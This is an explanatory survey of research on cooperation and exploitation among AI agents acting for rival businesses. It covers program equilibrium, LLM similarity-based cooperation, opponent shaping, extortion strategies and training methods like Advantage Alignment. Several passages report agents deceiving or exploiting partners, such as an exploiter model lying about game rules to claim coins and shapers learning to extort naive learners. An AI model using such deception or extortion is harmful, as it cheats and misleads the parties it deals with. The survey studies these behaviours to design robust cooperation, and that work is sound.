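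The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code, according to GPT-4o, which classified the programs. They were also the only agents that often wrote code mainly to mislead, yet they didn't score much better than their opponents. The agents told to avoid exploitation mostly wrote defences against what they had seen, and lost only moderate amounts to the other types.

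These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they seem. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first set of games and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves and don't need to read any code. Retaliation over ten rounds could explain the cooperation by itself. A single-round game would have tested the effect of reading code more directly.

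Cooperative programs did not always take over when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting point.

### Agents that expect to act alike

Two roasters may hire agents that run on the same model. If roaster A's agent expects roaster B's to reason exactly as it does, it might conclude that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and so choose to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in the 1980s.

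The argument is controversial. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. A's decision doesn't cause B's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever B does, so A should defect even against a copy of itself. According to evidential decision theory, A should also consider what its choice indicates about B's, and cooperating is good evidence that a copy will cooperate too. Program equilibrium doesn't depend on this dispute, because the code A submits does affect what B's program does.

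Exact copies are rare, since two owners usually give even the same model different instructions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to partial similarity. Let b be the chance that B would make the same change if A changed its move. Suppose both are cooperating and A considers defecting. A would get 3 if B kept cooperating and 1 if B defected too, so its expected payoff from defecting is 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b. Cooperating gives A 2, so it should keep cooperating if b is at least one half. With rivalry, the threshold is again (1 + 2β)/(2 + β).

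Nine models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The scores were made up at this stage. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. With a score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80% and never above that.

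In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos tested seven frontier models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy, so the other agent's identity wasn't what mattered to them.

A similarity score is useful only if it measures something relevant to the decision. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Some sources were relevant, such as answers to decision theory problems, and others were sequences of coin tosses or die rolls.

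- Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to scores from random sequences much as they did to meaningful ones.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored the random scores. But when the score was 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.
- GPT-5.4 mini had already ignored every score.

None of the models distinguished much between the other sources. They gave a personality questionnaire almost as much weight as a test of how the models behave in this game.

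The researchers then calculated real scores, usually as the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. They also had the models judge how similar they were after seeing each other's answers and reasoning. The table shows the average payoff when the models played with these scores. Mutual defection gives a payoff of 1, and mutual cooperation gives 2.

| Basis of the score | Score from matching answers | Models' own judgement |
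|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Decision-theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, and the resulting low similarity scores led them to defect. When they judged their similarity themselves, they considered themselves similar anyway and cooperated. This raised the average payoff, but such judgments are a poor basis for trusting a rival, which could write its reasoning to sound familiar. Even a rival that is genuinely similar could defect, as GPT-5.4 mini would with a 90% similarity score with Gemini, leaving Gemini with a payoff of 0.

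Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that pattern holds, future agents may be more willing to cooperate with partners like themselves. A reliable score would then be more useful, but an agent could also gain more from a false one.

### Making a clash less costly

Two agents may fail to agree even if they can inspect each other. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest aim. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Their version is "safe" because this holds however the agents would have played, so the agents' owners don't need to know who would win the dispute or what settlement would be fair.

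Suppose the roasters have filled a container but disagree about who gets the scarcest beans. Each agent can insist on having them or give way. If both insist, they cancel the whole order and get nothing. The owners can't foresee what their agents will do, but they can agree that if both insist, the agents will instead ship the container without the scarce beans, an outcome worth 1.5 to each roaster.

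| The agents' choices | Payoffs under the old instructions (A, B) | Payoffs under the new instructions (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A insists | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only B insists | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Both insist | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The new instructions also tell each agent to keep choosing as though a clash would still leave it with nothing. Without this second part, each agent would do better by insisting whatever the other did, because it would get 1.5 instead of 1 if the other insisted and 3 instead of 2 if the other gave way. Both would then always insist, and two agents that used to give way would get 1.5 each instead of 2.

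If the agents choose as before, neither owner can end up worse off. Suppose each agent insists half the time, which is an equilibrium under the old payoffs. They clash in a quarter of cases, and each owner's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.875. If the agents would never have clashed, the owners' payoffs stay the same.

The guarantee depends on the agents choosing as they did before. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Language models don't reliably do this, since their choices in such games change with the wording. An owner could also cheat. If B secretly tells its agent that a clash is now harmless, the agent will always insist. Against an agent that still insists half the time, B then averages 2.25 and A only 1.25, which is less than A averaged before the change. A therefore needs some way to check B's instructions,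 which again raises the problem of proving which code will run.

Owners may also respond to the new arrangement before their agents meet. If clashes do less damage, each owner has more reason to choose a tough agent. The comparison with what would have happened without the arrangement then becomes unreliable, because the owners chose their agents with it in mind.

The owners must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Shipping without the scarce beans might be worth 1 to A and 2 to B, while another fallback might be worth 2 to A and 1 to B. Both are better than a cancelled order, but each owner will argue for the one that favours it. Rivalry makes agreement harder. To an owner with β = 0.5, a payoff of 1 for itself and 2 for its competitor is worth zero, the same as cancelling the order, and a more rivalrous owner would rather cancel.

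## Training agents to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit

Owners who won't show each other their code can still use reinforcement learning to change how their agents behave. This training changes the models themselves, while CoopEval's simulation changed only how common each model was. But the most obvious way to train rivals makes them cooperate less.

### Why learners drift to defection

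Suppose that roaster A's agent cooperates with probability p each month and roaster B's with probability q, whatever happened before. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, A averages 1 − p + 2q a month. If A's training treats B's behaviour as fixed, it can raise A's payoff only by lowering p. B's training lowers q for the same reason, and eventually both agents defect.

Retaliation could make cooperation worthwhile, but an agent that starts out acting at random doesn't retaliate consistently. Early in training, cooperating therefore lowers each agent's reward by 1 and brings it nothing in return. Once both agents defect, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

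Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of simple agents this way 50 times on the repeated game. They call these agents naive learners. The paper's payoffs are the roasters' minus 3. On the roasters' scale, the naive learners ended up with 1.02 a round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three repeated games. Each model played against itself and learned to raise its own payoff. Although language models often cooperate before any such training, all of these models ended up playing greedily in all three games.

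One of the games, Trust-and-Split, lets the agents talk. In each round, each of two agents privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the agents share the coins in proportion to what they claimed. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

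Each agent averages 50 a round if both are honest and let the one with the winning hand take all ten coins, but only 27.5 if both always claim all ten. The trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all ten coins anyway.

### The trouble with kindness

An owner could instead train an agent to raise the two players' total payoff. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way averaged 49.9 with one another, almost the maximum. When they met greedy agents, they averaged 17.5 and the greedy agents averaged 50.6. The greedy agents therefore got only 0.7 more than they would have by playing as their partners did, while their partners got 32.4 less.

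An agent that will meet strangers has to cooperate with partners that cooperate, lose little to those that exploit it, and return to cooperation after a mistake. These aims conflict. Over ten rounds of the roasters' game with a partner that always defects, an agent gets 10 by always defecting, 9 by playing tit-for-tat and 0 by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat loses only one point to exploitation, but it prolongs retaliation that starts by mistake. An agent that avoids this by forgiving a third of defections gets only 6 against the constant defector.

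### Learning that takes the other learner into account

Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a training method in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. Such methods are called opponent shaping.

Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters that determine how the two agents play, and V_A and V_B their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇_A stands for the gradient with respect to θ_A, the direction in which changing A's parameters raises a quantity fastest. A naive learner changes its parameters by

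s ∇_A V_A

where s is the size of its learning step. This assumes that B will keep playing as it does now. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it will get after B has taken one naive learning step of its own, η ∇_B V_B, where η is the size of B's step. For small steps, that future payoff is approximately V_A plus B's step multiplied by ∇_B V_A, which measures how A's payoff changes with B's parameters. Differentiating through B's step gives the LOLA update:

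s ∇_A V_A + sη (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A∇_B V_B

The first term is the naive update, which raises A's payoff against B's current behaviour. The second is the product of ∇_B V_A, which identifies the changes in B's behaviour that would help A, and ∇_A∇_B V_B, which measures how A's behaviour alters the direction in which B learns. This product moves A towards behaviour that makes B learn what is good for A.

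In a single round of the roasters' game, B gains 1 by defecting whatever A does, so A has no influence on what B learns and the second term is zero. In the repeated game, A can influence what B learns by responding to B's earlier moves. Let r be the probability that A cooperates after B cooperates, minus the probability that A cooperates after B defects. As with retaliation based on an unreliable monitor, cooperating is then worth 2δr − 1 to B. At δ = 0.8 and r = 0.5, that is −0.2, and B learns to defect. At r = 0.7, it is +0.12, and B learns to cooperate. The second term in LOLA's update pushes r up, because A gains when B cooperates and a higher r gives B more reason to cooperate.

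When both agents used LOLA, they mostly learned to play tit-for-tat. The table gives average payoffs per round on the roasters' scale for agents that could calculate their gradients exactly.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| LOLA and an agent that expects its opponent to use LOLA | 1.86 | 1.83 |

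Owners do better by switching their agent from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two methods the rival uses. The last row shows what happened when a more sophisticated learner tried to exploit LOLA. It failed, and both agents earned less than two LOLA agents would have. But Foerster and colleagues tried only exploiters that learn in small steps, and warned that a wider search might find one that succeeds.

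LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters, which a rival is unlikely to share. An agent can estimate them from the opponent's moves, though this works less well. In a coin-collecting game like the one Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

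Another flaw is that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead because they expect the other to give way. It restores a term that LOLA left out, which accounts for how A's own changes affect how much a change in B is worth to A. The resulting method blends LOLA with a more stable update and has stronger guarantees that learning will settle down.

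### Extortion

These corrections still required knowing how the opponent learns, and they looked only a few learning steps ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. Each move in the long game is a choice of strategy for an entire match. After each match, the opponent learns and the shaping agent picks its next strategy. The shaping agent's reward is its total over all the matches (100 matches in the paper's simplest games), so it can learn by trial and error to steer an opponent without knowing how that opponent learns.

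The shaper learned to extort naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It also learned to exploit LOLA agents, so the resistance to exploitation that Foerster and colleagues had found did not extend to this kind of opponent.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, had discovered extortion mathematically. They proved that a player can choose a strategy that forces this relation between the players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does:

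extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (opponent's payoff − P)

P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 2, the extortioner's payoff always exceeds P by twice as much as its opponent's does. A longer memory doesn't help the opponent change this ratio.

In the roasters' game, A can enforce a factor of 2 with a slightly stingy version of tit-for-tat, cooperating 80% of the time after B cooperates and never after B defects. The table gives average payoffs over a long game.

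| How often B cooperates | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Always | 1.6 | 2.2 |

B always gains by cooperating more, so if B is a naive learner, it ends up cooperating every time. It then gets 1.6 instead of the 2 it would get from fair cooperation, and A gets 2.2. In simulations with a factor of 5 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Press and Dyson found that a learner that improved by small steps always reached full cooperation. It ended with 1.59 and the extortioner with 3.94, compared with 3 each from mutual cooperation.

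People can also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments that paired people with programs. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

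An opponent that recognizes the extortion can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner lowers its demand. This works only if the extortioner adapts to the refusal. If its strategy is fixed, refusing only costs the opponent money. Rivalry makes refusal more likely, because each unit that B gains also gives A χ units. An agent with rivalry weight β prefers mutual defection to being extorted if βχ is above 1, so an extortion factor of 2 fails against any agent with β above one half.

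### When two shapers meet

Two agents with fixed extortion strategies do badly together, because if each must gain twice as much as the other, neither can gain anything and both get 1. Two extortioners that keep learning can do much better. If A replies to cooperation with cooperation 80% of the time and the game is almost sure to continue, B loses 1 by cooperating but gets back 1.6 on average in the next round, so training makes B more cooperative. The same is true for A, and as each replies more generously, both move from extortion towards full cooperation.

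Lu and colleagues got this result by training each shaper only against naive learners at first, then gradually replacing them with another shaper. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why the naive learners matter. A shaper can see a naive learner change from match to match, so it learns that retaliation and rewards for cooperation affect how its opponent plays. This moves the shaper away from defection and towards extortion, and meeting other shapers then moves it from extortion towards cooperation. In groups containing both, the shapers learned to cooperate even if they had begun by always defecting, whereas groups of shapers alone stayed in mutual defection.

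The same account explains LOLA's success. LOLA models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's current strategy. When it looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled opponent stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper, so both pulls act on the agent. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look many steps ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

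Meulemans and colleagues also corrected an error in how shapers learn from experience. A naive learner usually plays a batch of matches in parallel and then updates once on all of them, so each move by the shaper slightly affects every later match, not just the current one. Lu and colleagues' method gave too much weight to the current match and did not capture these later effects. With the same neural network, the older method left the whole group defecting, while the corrected one led the shapers to cooperate.

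The corrected method also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Shapers got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but split it more evenly when paired with each other. The naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained by the older methods.

A roaster whose agent learns naively from its dealings could therefore end up cooperating on a shaper's terms. The roaster would do better than under mutual defection but worse than with a fair joint order.

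### Working out the partner during the game

Some agents adapt to a partner by using what has already happened in the game, without changing their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and language models do it when they respond to earlier messages. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether this ability could replace the naive learners that shapers had needed.

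The agents were small neural networks, not language models, trained on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies chosen at random. It wasn't told which kind of partner it had and had to infer this from the partner's moves. The agents learned to cooperate with one another under two different training methods, neither of which modelled the opponent's learning.

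The agents ended in mutual defection if they met only other learners or were told who their partner was. In either case, they didn't need to learn how to work out what kind of partner they had during the game.

Weis and colleagues took the process apart to see how it worked:

1. An agent trained only against the random strategies learned to identify its partner and switch to the best reply within a single game.
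2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They then trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative.

The second step points to a risk in deploying adaptable agents. Freezing an agent's parameters stops a rival from shaping it through training, but the rival may still be able to shape it during the game. Weis and colleagues' main experiments measured how well the final agents cooperated with one another, but did not test whether a new opponent could still extort them.

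*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended shaping to language models. It made one of two agents a shaper and found that, through play alone, the shaper could influence what the other agent learned. Piche and colleagues describe this as steering opponents towards play that the shaper can exploit, and they set out to train models that cooperate without being exploitable.

### Training language models to reciprocate

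The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used on models with billions of them. Piche and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proves that earlier shaping methods implicitly did something similar.

An agent's advantage in a round is how much better its move turned out for it than it could have expected on average. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment gives A's move this credit instead:

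A's advantage + wδ × (A's record) × (B's advantage)

A's record is the sum of its advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more. The weight w sets the strength of the added term. Moves that help B get extra credit if the game has been going well for A and lose credit if it has been going badly.

Suppose A makes a cooperative move with an advantage of −1 for itself and +2 for B, and wδ is 1. If A's record is +1, the move's credit is −1 + 2 = 1, so A learns to cooperate in situations like this. If the record is −1, the credit is −1 − 2 = −3, so A learns not to cooperate. The result resembles tit-for-tat, but the agent can learn it in games where nobody has defined which moves count as cooperating. But if w is too high, an agent can earn credit for harming both itself and its partner, because a negative record multiplied by a negative advantage for the partner is positive.

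Training requires knowing both players' payoffs. An owner who trains its model against copies of itself knows both, and the finished agent doesn't need them.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, eight times on each game. Each agent sometimes played older versions of itself so that it would not adapt only to its latest copy. The table shows the results in Trust-and-Split.

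| Training | With agents of the same kind | Against greedy agents | Greedy agents' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Raise the total (kind) | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against greedy partners, the reciprocating agents lost only 1.3 by not being greedy themselves, whereas the kind agents lost 10. The reciprocating agents also returned to cooperation when a greedy partner began to cooperate again. They learned this by trial and error. Prompting agents to play tit-for-tat without this training worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

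The method is unreliable in a way the averages don't show, because two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If agents from those two runs earned 27.5 when playing with their own kind, agents from the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

The two failed runs may also explain why the agents seemed to exploit kind partners. Across all eight runs, the agents averaged 44.9 and their kind partners 37.1, which Piche and colleagues describe as partly exploitative. But if the failed runs did as well against kind partners as other greedy agents did, the six successful runs averaged about 43 and their partners about 44. In a game without messages, where agents divide hats, books and balls, the same correction would still leave the six successful runs with about 131 to an unconditional cooperator's 114.

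Playing against older versions mattered most in that game. Without it, the agents earned an average of 83 instead of 111, the same as greedy agents. Playing against older versions made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. When the researchers kept the older versions but removed the added term from the credit, the agents became greedy in every run.

### Tests against trained exploiters

A greedy agent that wasn't trained against its opponent is a fairly weak test of whether that opponent can be exploited, because it hasn't learned the opponent's weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore froze several agents and trained a new agent against each in Trust-and-Split, rewarding the new agent only for its own payoff.

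| Frozen opponent | Runs | What the new agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 3 | to exploit it, after about 50 training steps |
| GPT-5 nano, low reasoning effort | 1 | to exploit it, after about 150 training steps |
| Advantage Alignment agents | 8 | to cooperate |

The exploiter sometimes lied about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. The larger model accepted this, and in one example it spent its reasoning on arithmetic rather than on whether the other agent was deceiving it. More reasoning might have protected the model, but the researchers tested it only at low reasoning effort.

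At least one set of trained agents has withstood opponents built to exploit them, but those opponents learned by the same ordinary method that produces greedy agents. A broader search might find a way to exploit these agents, as it did with LOLA. Every game lasted ten rounds, so a perfect exploiter would have claimed all the coins in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. The opponents may have settled on cooperation because the gain from doing this is small.

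The exploiters also had no rivalry (β = 0), meaning they placed no value on reducing their partner's payoff. If an agent with the losing hand claims all ten coins when its partner does too, it gains 5 and reduces its partner's payoff by 50. That outcome is worth 5 to an agent with β = 0, but 30 (5 + 0.5 × 50) to an agent with β = 0.5. Resistance to exploiters that maximize only their own payoff is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a rival.

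It is unclear whether the training works on other models. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo3 7B, another small open model, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The games also had only two players.

### Training for caution

An agent can also prepare for unreliable partners without trying to influence them. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that agents trained together often fail with new partners, partly because one learns to free-ride, leaving the work to the other. They train each agent to do well even if its partner departs from its usual behaviour. They prove that in collaborative games this caution can reduce or remove free-riding and lead to better equilibria. In tests that included a language-model task, the agents worked reliably with new partners.

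Those partners were unfamiliar rather than hostile, and the games were collaborative, so the results don't show that cautious agents can withstand a rival trained to exploit them.

Caution can also prevent cooperation. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) trained agents on a stag hunt and added random noise to the partner's choices. Risk-averse agents chose to hunt together about 10% of the time, compared with about 75% for agents with ordinary training and more than 92% for risk-seeking ones.

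The two results are compatible because the safe choice differs between the games. When two agents share a task, one that fears its partner will shirk may do more of the work itself. In a stag hunt, an agent with the same fear avoids the joint hunt. A roaster's agent that is 90% sure of its partner should commit to the container, because it needs to be only 75% sure. An agent that considers only the worst case compares the 0 it would get if abandoned with the 3 it would get from the wholesaler, and chooses the wholesaler. It will do so however strong the evidence that its partner will commit, unless an abandoned agent is guaranteed at least 3.

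## Building a joint plan that limits what a disloyal member can gain

Owners can seldom be certain that training has made another roaster's agent loyal, and a disloyal agent may behave well for a long time, as DeepMind's patient deviator did. But they can design the joint plan so that an agent that cheats at any point gains little and does little harm to the others, which gives even a cautious agent less reason to stay out.

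### Splitting an exchange into parts

Suppose the roasters' agents trade work. A's agent will analyse the harvest forecasts for B, and B's agent will prepare A's import papers. Each job costs 60 to do and is worth 100 to the other roaster, so each roaster gains 40 if both agents deliver.

If the two agents hand over everything at once, an agent that delivers nothing gets 100 instead of 40 and leaves its partner with a loss of 60. To deter this, an outside penalty, such as a lost deposit, must be at least 60.

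Suppose they divide each job into ten equal parts, swap one part at a time, and stop for good if either fails to deliver. Each part costs 6 and is worth 10. An agent never saves more than 6 by withholding a part, so a penalty of 6 is enough. The table shows what happens without a penalty, assuming the agents would otherwise have completed the exchange.

| Part withheld | Cost saved | Later gains lost | Cheat's net gain | Victim's total |
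|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 36 | −30 | −6 |
| 2nd | 6 | 32 | −26 | −2 |
| 3rd | 6 | 28 | −22 | 2 |
| 8th | 6 | 8 | −2 | 22 |
| 9th | 6 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 10th | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 |

The plan still needs a penalty for cheating because nothing follows the tenth part. Without one, the exchange unravels by backward induction, like any series with a known last round. But splitting the exchange into ten parts cuts the penalty needed from 60 to 6. It also protects the victim, which ends up no worse off than if it had stayed out, unless its partner cheats in one of the first two parts.

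Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, proposed this kind of exchange for software agents, which can vanish easily and may operate under different laws. At every step, each agent should gain more from the rest of the exchange than from disappearing with what it has received. They worked out the largest delivery or payment that satisfies this rule at each point, and gave a fast method for finding a safe order of deliveries. The method works only if the value of each item doesn't depend on the others. This may not hold for import papers, which might be worth nothing to A when half completed.

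Smaller parts also mean more handovers. If checking each handover reduces each agent's gain by 1, ten parts reduce a roaster's gain from 40 to 30, and forty parts reduce it to zero.

Rivals need a larger penalty because they also value the 10 their partner loses when they withhold a part. For an agent with rivalry weight β, the penalty must be at least 6 + 10β. At β = 0.5, the minimum is 11, compared with 110 if the agents exchange everything at once. The later parts are also worth less to a rival, so the penalty is needed to deter it from withholding any of the last six parts, rather than only the last two.

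Agents that are not rivals could end a joint plan by exchanging something they lose nothing by handing over, such as the passwords to files they have already sent. Neither would gain by withholding its password. But a rival would have a reason to withhold it, because it benefits from leaving its partner with a useless file.

A third party could hold the deposits and act only if an exchange fails. Sandholm and Wang, in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, compare this with methods that use reputation and methods that use no third party. Whether a method can work depends partly on the cost of transfers, what an agent loses by defecting, and the fees for holding the goods or money.

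### Starting small

An agent that doubts its partner can make the first exchange smaller than later ones. *Starting Small and Commitment*, by the economist Watson, models long-term partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and decide together how much to put at stake. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time. This allows trustworthy partners to cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

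In a simple example, A thinks there is only a 10% chance that B is loyal. If B is loyal, there is an 80% chance after each exchange that both will want another. If B is a cheat, that chance is only 40%, because its owner plans to leave the market soon. Such a cheat would rather take 100 now than keep cooperating.

If exchanges are full-sized from the start, A expects to gain 200 over time from a loyal partner and lose 60 to a cheat. On average it loses 34, so it should refuse. But suppose the first exchange is 5% of full size and each later one is 50% larger than the one before, until exchanges reach full size in the ninth. A then loses only 3 to a cheat and expects to gain about 67 from a loyal partner, for an average gain of about 4.

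The stakes can't rise much faster than this, or a cheat would do better to wait. It gets 5 by withholding its work in the first exchange. If it delivers and cheats in the next one, it gets 2 now and has a 40% chance of getting 7.5, for an expected total of 5. A single small trial followed by a full-sized exchange would be a poor test, because an agent that passed the trial and then cheated could expect 42.

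A therefore has to guess how patient a cheat might be. Under this schedule, a 50% chance of another exchange would be enough to make a cheat wait until the stakes were close to full size.

Once two partners have begun to trust each other, they may want to renegotiate their plan and skip the remaining small steps. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that a strong condition on such renegotiation selects a single equilibrium, in which the partners start small.

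### Giving up the means to cheat

Agents can also take turns giving up actions they could use against each other. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has a third option, "Painful", which hurts both players. For the roasters, "Painful" might mean cancelling the whole order. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B plays Painful |
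|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A plays Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If neither gives anything up, both defect and get 1. They can reach mutual cooperation in two steps:

1. A gives up defecting, for example by closing the account it would use to buy privately. If the disarmament stopped here, B would defect, A would respond with Painful, and each would get 0.5.
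2. B gives up defecting too, because it expects 3 by continuing and only 0.5 by stopping. Cooperating is now the best move for both, and each gets 3.

Without the Painful option, the first step would be a mistake, because B could defect against a disarmed A and get 4. An agent that goes first should therefore give up its means of exploiting its partner but keep some means of punishing it.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Deng and Conitzer have the players disarm gradually, by lowering the highest probability with which each may defect. Because neither player wants to take the last step, Deng and Conitzer stop the process at random, so that neither knows which step will be the last.

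Let q be the chance of stopping after each step, and let each step multiply a player's limit on defecting by k. With the payoffs above, neither player gains by halting the process early if q is at most 2/3 and k is at least 1/(3(1 − q)). A step can therefore reduce the limit by up to 63% when q is 10%, but by at most a third when q is 50%. As q approaches zero, each player's expected payoff approaches 3. Deng and Conitzer prove a general result like the folk theorem, but for games played only once.

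A limit on a probability is hard to check, because B can't tell from one defection whether A had a 10% or 90% chance of defecting. *Disarmament Games With Resource* has the players give up resources instead, which rules out every action that requires them. The same kind of result holds if players can give up a fraction of a resource, such as part of a roaster's purchasing budget.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines when promises to give up particular actions are safe Pareto improvements, like the roasters' agreement to ship without the scarce beans. Others can verify these promises afterwards by looking at what the agent did. Deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. Deng and Conitzer's problem of deciding whether players can reach a given outcome by removing whole actions is equally hard.

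Disarming late is safer but wastes some of the benefit. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) compares two kinds of equilibrium in a simplified version of the game, where players score for supply centres they hold without units to defend them. If everyone waits until the last turn to disband their units, nobody has time to exploit a disarmed neighbour, but everyone scores for only one turn. If they disband earlier, they score more, but they must be able to act together against any player that rebuilds its units.

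### Leaving at a price

A member may have an honest reason to leave a joint plan, such as a better offer. Banning it from leaving can waste that offer or push the member into cheating. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes letting either party leave if it pays the other an amount they agreed on in advance. Mitsubishi has used such contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

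In the main example, one party pays another to do a job. Suppose roaster A wants roaster B to roast a batch of beans. A may later find another roaster who would do it for anything from 0 to 100, and B may find another customer who would pay anything from 0 to 110, with every amount equally likely. On average, A would pay 50 elsewhere and B would earn 55, so no binding contract suits both.

They can instead agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit price of 30 for A and 20 for B. B decides first whether to leave. A leaves if it finds an offer below 22.5, because it would then pay less in total, including the exit price of 30, than the contract price of 52.5.

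If B considered only its own offers, it would leave for anything above 72.5. But there is a 22.5% chance that A will leave and pay B 30, so B waits for an offer above 87. It therefore turns down some offers better than the contract, which wastes part of the possible gain. Both agents still do better than they would without a contract.

| | A's average cost | B's average income |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
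| Contract with exit prices | 45.8 | 61.7 |

A contract with well-chosen exit prices never does worse than a ban on leaving, because the parties can set the prices so high that nobody leaves. Sandholm and Lesser show that both parties can do strictly better than under a ban if A might find a roaster who charges less than B expects to earn elsewhere, or if B might find a customer who pays more than A expects to pay elsewhere. Nobody has to check why a member left, so members gain nothing by lying about their reasons.

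A low exit price encourages a rival to leave, because leaving still hurts its partner. If the partner loses 40 when the agent leaves and the exit price is 20, an agent with rivalry weight β = 0.5 will leave for any gain above 10. If the exit price equals the partner's loss, the partner ends up no worse off, so the agent leaves only for a gain above 40, whatever its rivalry weight.

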